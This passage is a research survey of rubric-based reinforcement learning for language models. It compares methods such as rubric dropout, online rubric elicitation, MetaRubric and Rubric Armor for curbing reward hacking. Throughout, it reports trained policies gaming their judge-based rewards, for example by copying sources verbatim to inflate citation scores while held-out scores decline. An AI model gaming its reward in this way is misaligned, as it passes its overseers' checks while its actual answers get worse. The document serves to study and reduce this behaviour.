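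The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored answers to separate test questions, using rubrics held out from training. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points after its peak.

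This table gives Claude's scores. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
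| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 7 points but hardly changed most of the peaks, so it slowed the decline more than it improved the best policy. The difference lasted when the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the training questions.

The gains in medicine are less certain. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and the late averages were 26.2 and 23.1. The second is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The larger gains in science are harder to attribute to chance.

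A fixed list of criteria seems to make hacking worse, but hacking also happens without one. With 50% dropout, no particular criterion was certain to be included at any step, yet the larger science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

Dropout may help by adding noise. Let f be the share of criteria removed. If each criterion has the same independent chance of removal, the variance of an answer's lead over its group, in points before any rescaling, is

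f(1 − f) × Σ (lead on each criterion)².

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. At 50% dropout, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The reward is therefore noisier for tricks that satisfy one criterion than for improvements that satisfy several.

The same noise would also affect a single essential criterion. Emergency advice, worth 5 points in the chest-pain rubric, would count for nothing half the time. The researchers treat noise as a motivation for the method, not an established explanation. They found that dropout helped most with demanding criteria. In science, the share of criteria about comparisons that Claude credited rose from 42% to 56% in the larger policy, while the share for criteria requiring examples rose only from 60% to 63%.

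Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only an eighth of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The method needs no extra calls to the judge. But it can't restore a criterion that the author left out, and it does little about judge errors. In medicine, criteria that GPT-4o mini credited but Claude rejected still made up 37% of the total for the larger policy, compared with 40% without dropout.

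### Adding criteria during training

A rubric that changes in response to the policy's answers might catch faults that its author didn't expect. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started with human-written rubrics and added criteria at every training step. For each prompt, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into about eight new criteria.

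The method has a theoretical motivation. If a judge applies the listed criteria correctly, the error in a training update is at most

C × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where C depends on how strongly the policy's answer probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Adding the right criteria therefore lowers the limit on the error. The result says nothing about judge errors, or about new criteria that people wouldn't endorse.

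With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the added criteria raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, from 46.4% to 55.0%. After correction for answer length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, compared with 28.2% for the untrained model. Most of the apparent gain therefore came with longer answers, which weren't necessarily better. In a separate run on expert questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

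*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write research reports. GPT-4.1 first searched for information on each question and wrote a rubric from what it found. During training, GPT-4.1 added criteria that rewarded useful new content or penalized bad habits. For example, the model being trained can raise its citation score by copying its sources word for word, and a new criterion can penalize this.

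The method discards any added criterion on which all the sampled answers get the same score and keeps those that separate the answers most. Without the changing criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew during training. This fits the idea that a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model being trained changes.

Giving more weight to criteria that separate the answers may not be enough by itself. *Rubric Dropout* tested a simplified version of POW3R, which does this within a fixed rubric. The simplified version's late medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary reward. The difference is small for single runs, but there is no sign of a benefit.

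The knowledge used to write the criteria also affected the results. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, Shao and colleagues trained a model that initially averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. Its average rose to 54.8 with general criteria, 55.6 with criteria written from GPT-4.1's own knowledge, and 56.7 with criteria based on a search. The runs with the highest training reward didn't necessarily do best on the benchmarks, and the researchers suspect that policies were still learning the training judge's preferences.

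### When better wording isn't enough

Improving a rubric does little good if the judge gives credit for things an answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* tested for this problem by taking 1,000 answers and deleting the text that a criterion required. GPT-4o mini still gave credit for 82% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini for 70%. When the researchers deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93% and 95%. The required content affected the verdicts, but much less than it should have.

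In the proposed method, the judge scores three things: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer's credit is the lowest of the three scores. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails and rewords ambiguous criteria. It accepts a new wording only if that improves agreement with a panel of stronger judges and a separate review finds the original meaning unchanged. These checks are meant to keep the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does.

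On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered with yes, no or maybe, three small models scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher with *MetaRubric* than with ordinary GRPO and a judge that never changed. But variants of GRPO without the revisions came close. The best of them scored 76.6%, 76.6% and 70.8% on the three models, compared with 78.4%, 76.8% and 72.0% for *MetaRubric*. Much of the largest gain may therefore reflect ordinary GRPO's poor result with one model.

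Removing parts of the method gives better evidence about the revisions. With the full method, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 13.0 on hard HealthBench questions. Keeping both the wording and weights of the criteria fixed lowered that score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2.

The researchers also trained a new policy on the finished rubric without further changes. This recovered only 5% of the gain on those HealthBench questions and 21% on a test with dental X-rays. Both scores were lower than with ordinary GRPO. A rubric revised to suit a trained policy may work poorly for an untrained one, so part of the benefit may come from revising it at the right time. All these results come from single runs. The method also requires a judge that gives several scores for each criterion, a stronger panel to check revisions, and a second version of every prompt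 with one fact changed.

### Penalties and general requirements

Adding the same few criteria to every rubric is much simpler. He et al. did this in RIFL, the method they used to stop a policy from declaring its own success, but they did not report how often the policy did so.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect of a similar change. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric. This criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. They gave it the average weight of a ProRubric group, so it counted for far more than an ordinary item.

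| Reward | Appropriateness without the criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Coverage didn't fall with either the weighted sum or ProRubric. With the weighted sum, adding one new criterion recovered nearly as much appropriateness as grouping the old criteria did, which weakens the study's claim that aggregation is the main problem. The gains from the two changes largely added up, so the changes seem to address partly different faults.

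The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some of the improvement would be expected from training on something close to the test. The training judge also often misapplied the criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts that the untrained model's answers failed it, and rated 52% of them unjustified. The policy may still have benefited because the criterion discouraged padding.

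The experiment also partly tests Mahmoud and colleagues' suspicion that rubrics reward content too much and penalize faults too little, and the result supports it.

General criteria don't always help. When Rezaei and colleagues added a fixed set of general requirements to their human-written rubrics, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but the length-corrected rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%, about as much as it did with criteria tailored to each prompt. The fixed requirements take much less compute during training, but someone still has to write them, and they can cover only faults that their writer expects.

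### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's weaknesses before the policy can exploit them. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

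In one example, the question asks for the capital of France. The original rubric gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the continent. In the chest-pain example, the same process could catch the false claim about pain spreading to the left arm, but only if the attacking model generated that claim and the judge identified it as false.

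Across nine sets of answer pairs, scores from the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. The repairs hardly changed the number of criteria, so the improvement didn't come just from adding more. Describing possible defects without writing the bad answers raised the rate to only 71.7%, which suggests that concrete examples are important.

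The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics, including every comparison that corrected for length or formatting. The gains were often modest. On Qwen3-4B, for example, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with rubrics written directly. Yang and colleagues didn't track a reference score throughout training, so although the policies improved, the results don't directly show that they hacked less.

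Each rubric takes several rounds of model calls to build, but it only has to be built once. Mistakes by the judge that confirms defects can also end up in the rubric. The process searches for answers that expose missing or vague criteria, while a policy can search over hundreds of steps for text that misleads the training judge.

### Optimizing less

A developer can also leave the rubric alone and limit how hard the policy optimizes it. In the dropout experiment, stopping the 8-billion-parameter science policy trained without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Stopping at the peak requires a reference judge that can detect it. In that study, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers could use it only for occasional checks.

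A KL penalty has a similar effect without a reference judge, but the developer has to choose its strength. The penalty worked better when combined with a better reward. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored only 27.9 and 27.7. Compared with the untrained model, ProRubric with this penalty scored about 6 points lower on appropriateness and about 4 points higher on coverage.

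For one comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B without reinforcement learning, by having it imitate published answers that each had the highest rubric score among six attempts. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and coverage improved about as much as with ProRubric. Rubric scores may therefore be useful for choosing among a few ordinary answers, even when optimizing against them for hundreds of steps makes answers worse.

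The imitated answers may also have come from a stronger model, which could account for much of the improvement. The method also hurt performance outside medicine. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 12 points lower than the untrained model on GPQA-Diamond, while reinforcement learning with the weighted sum raised that score by about 7 points.
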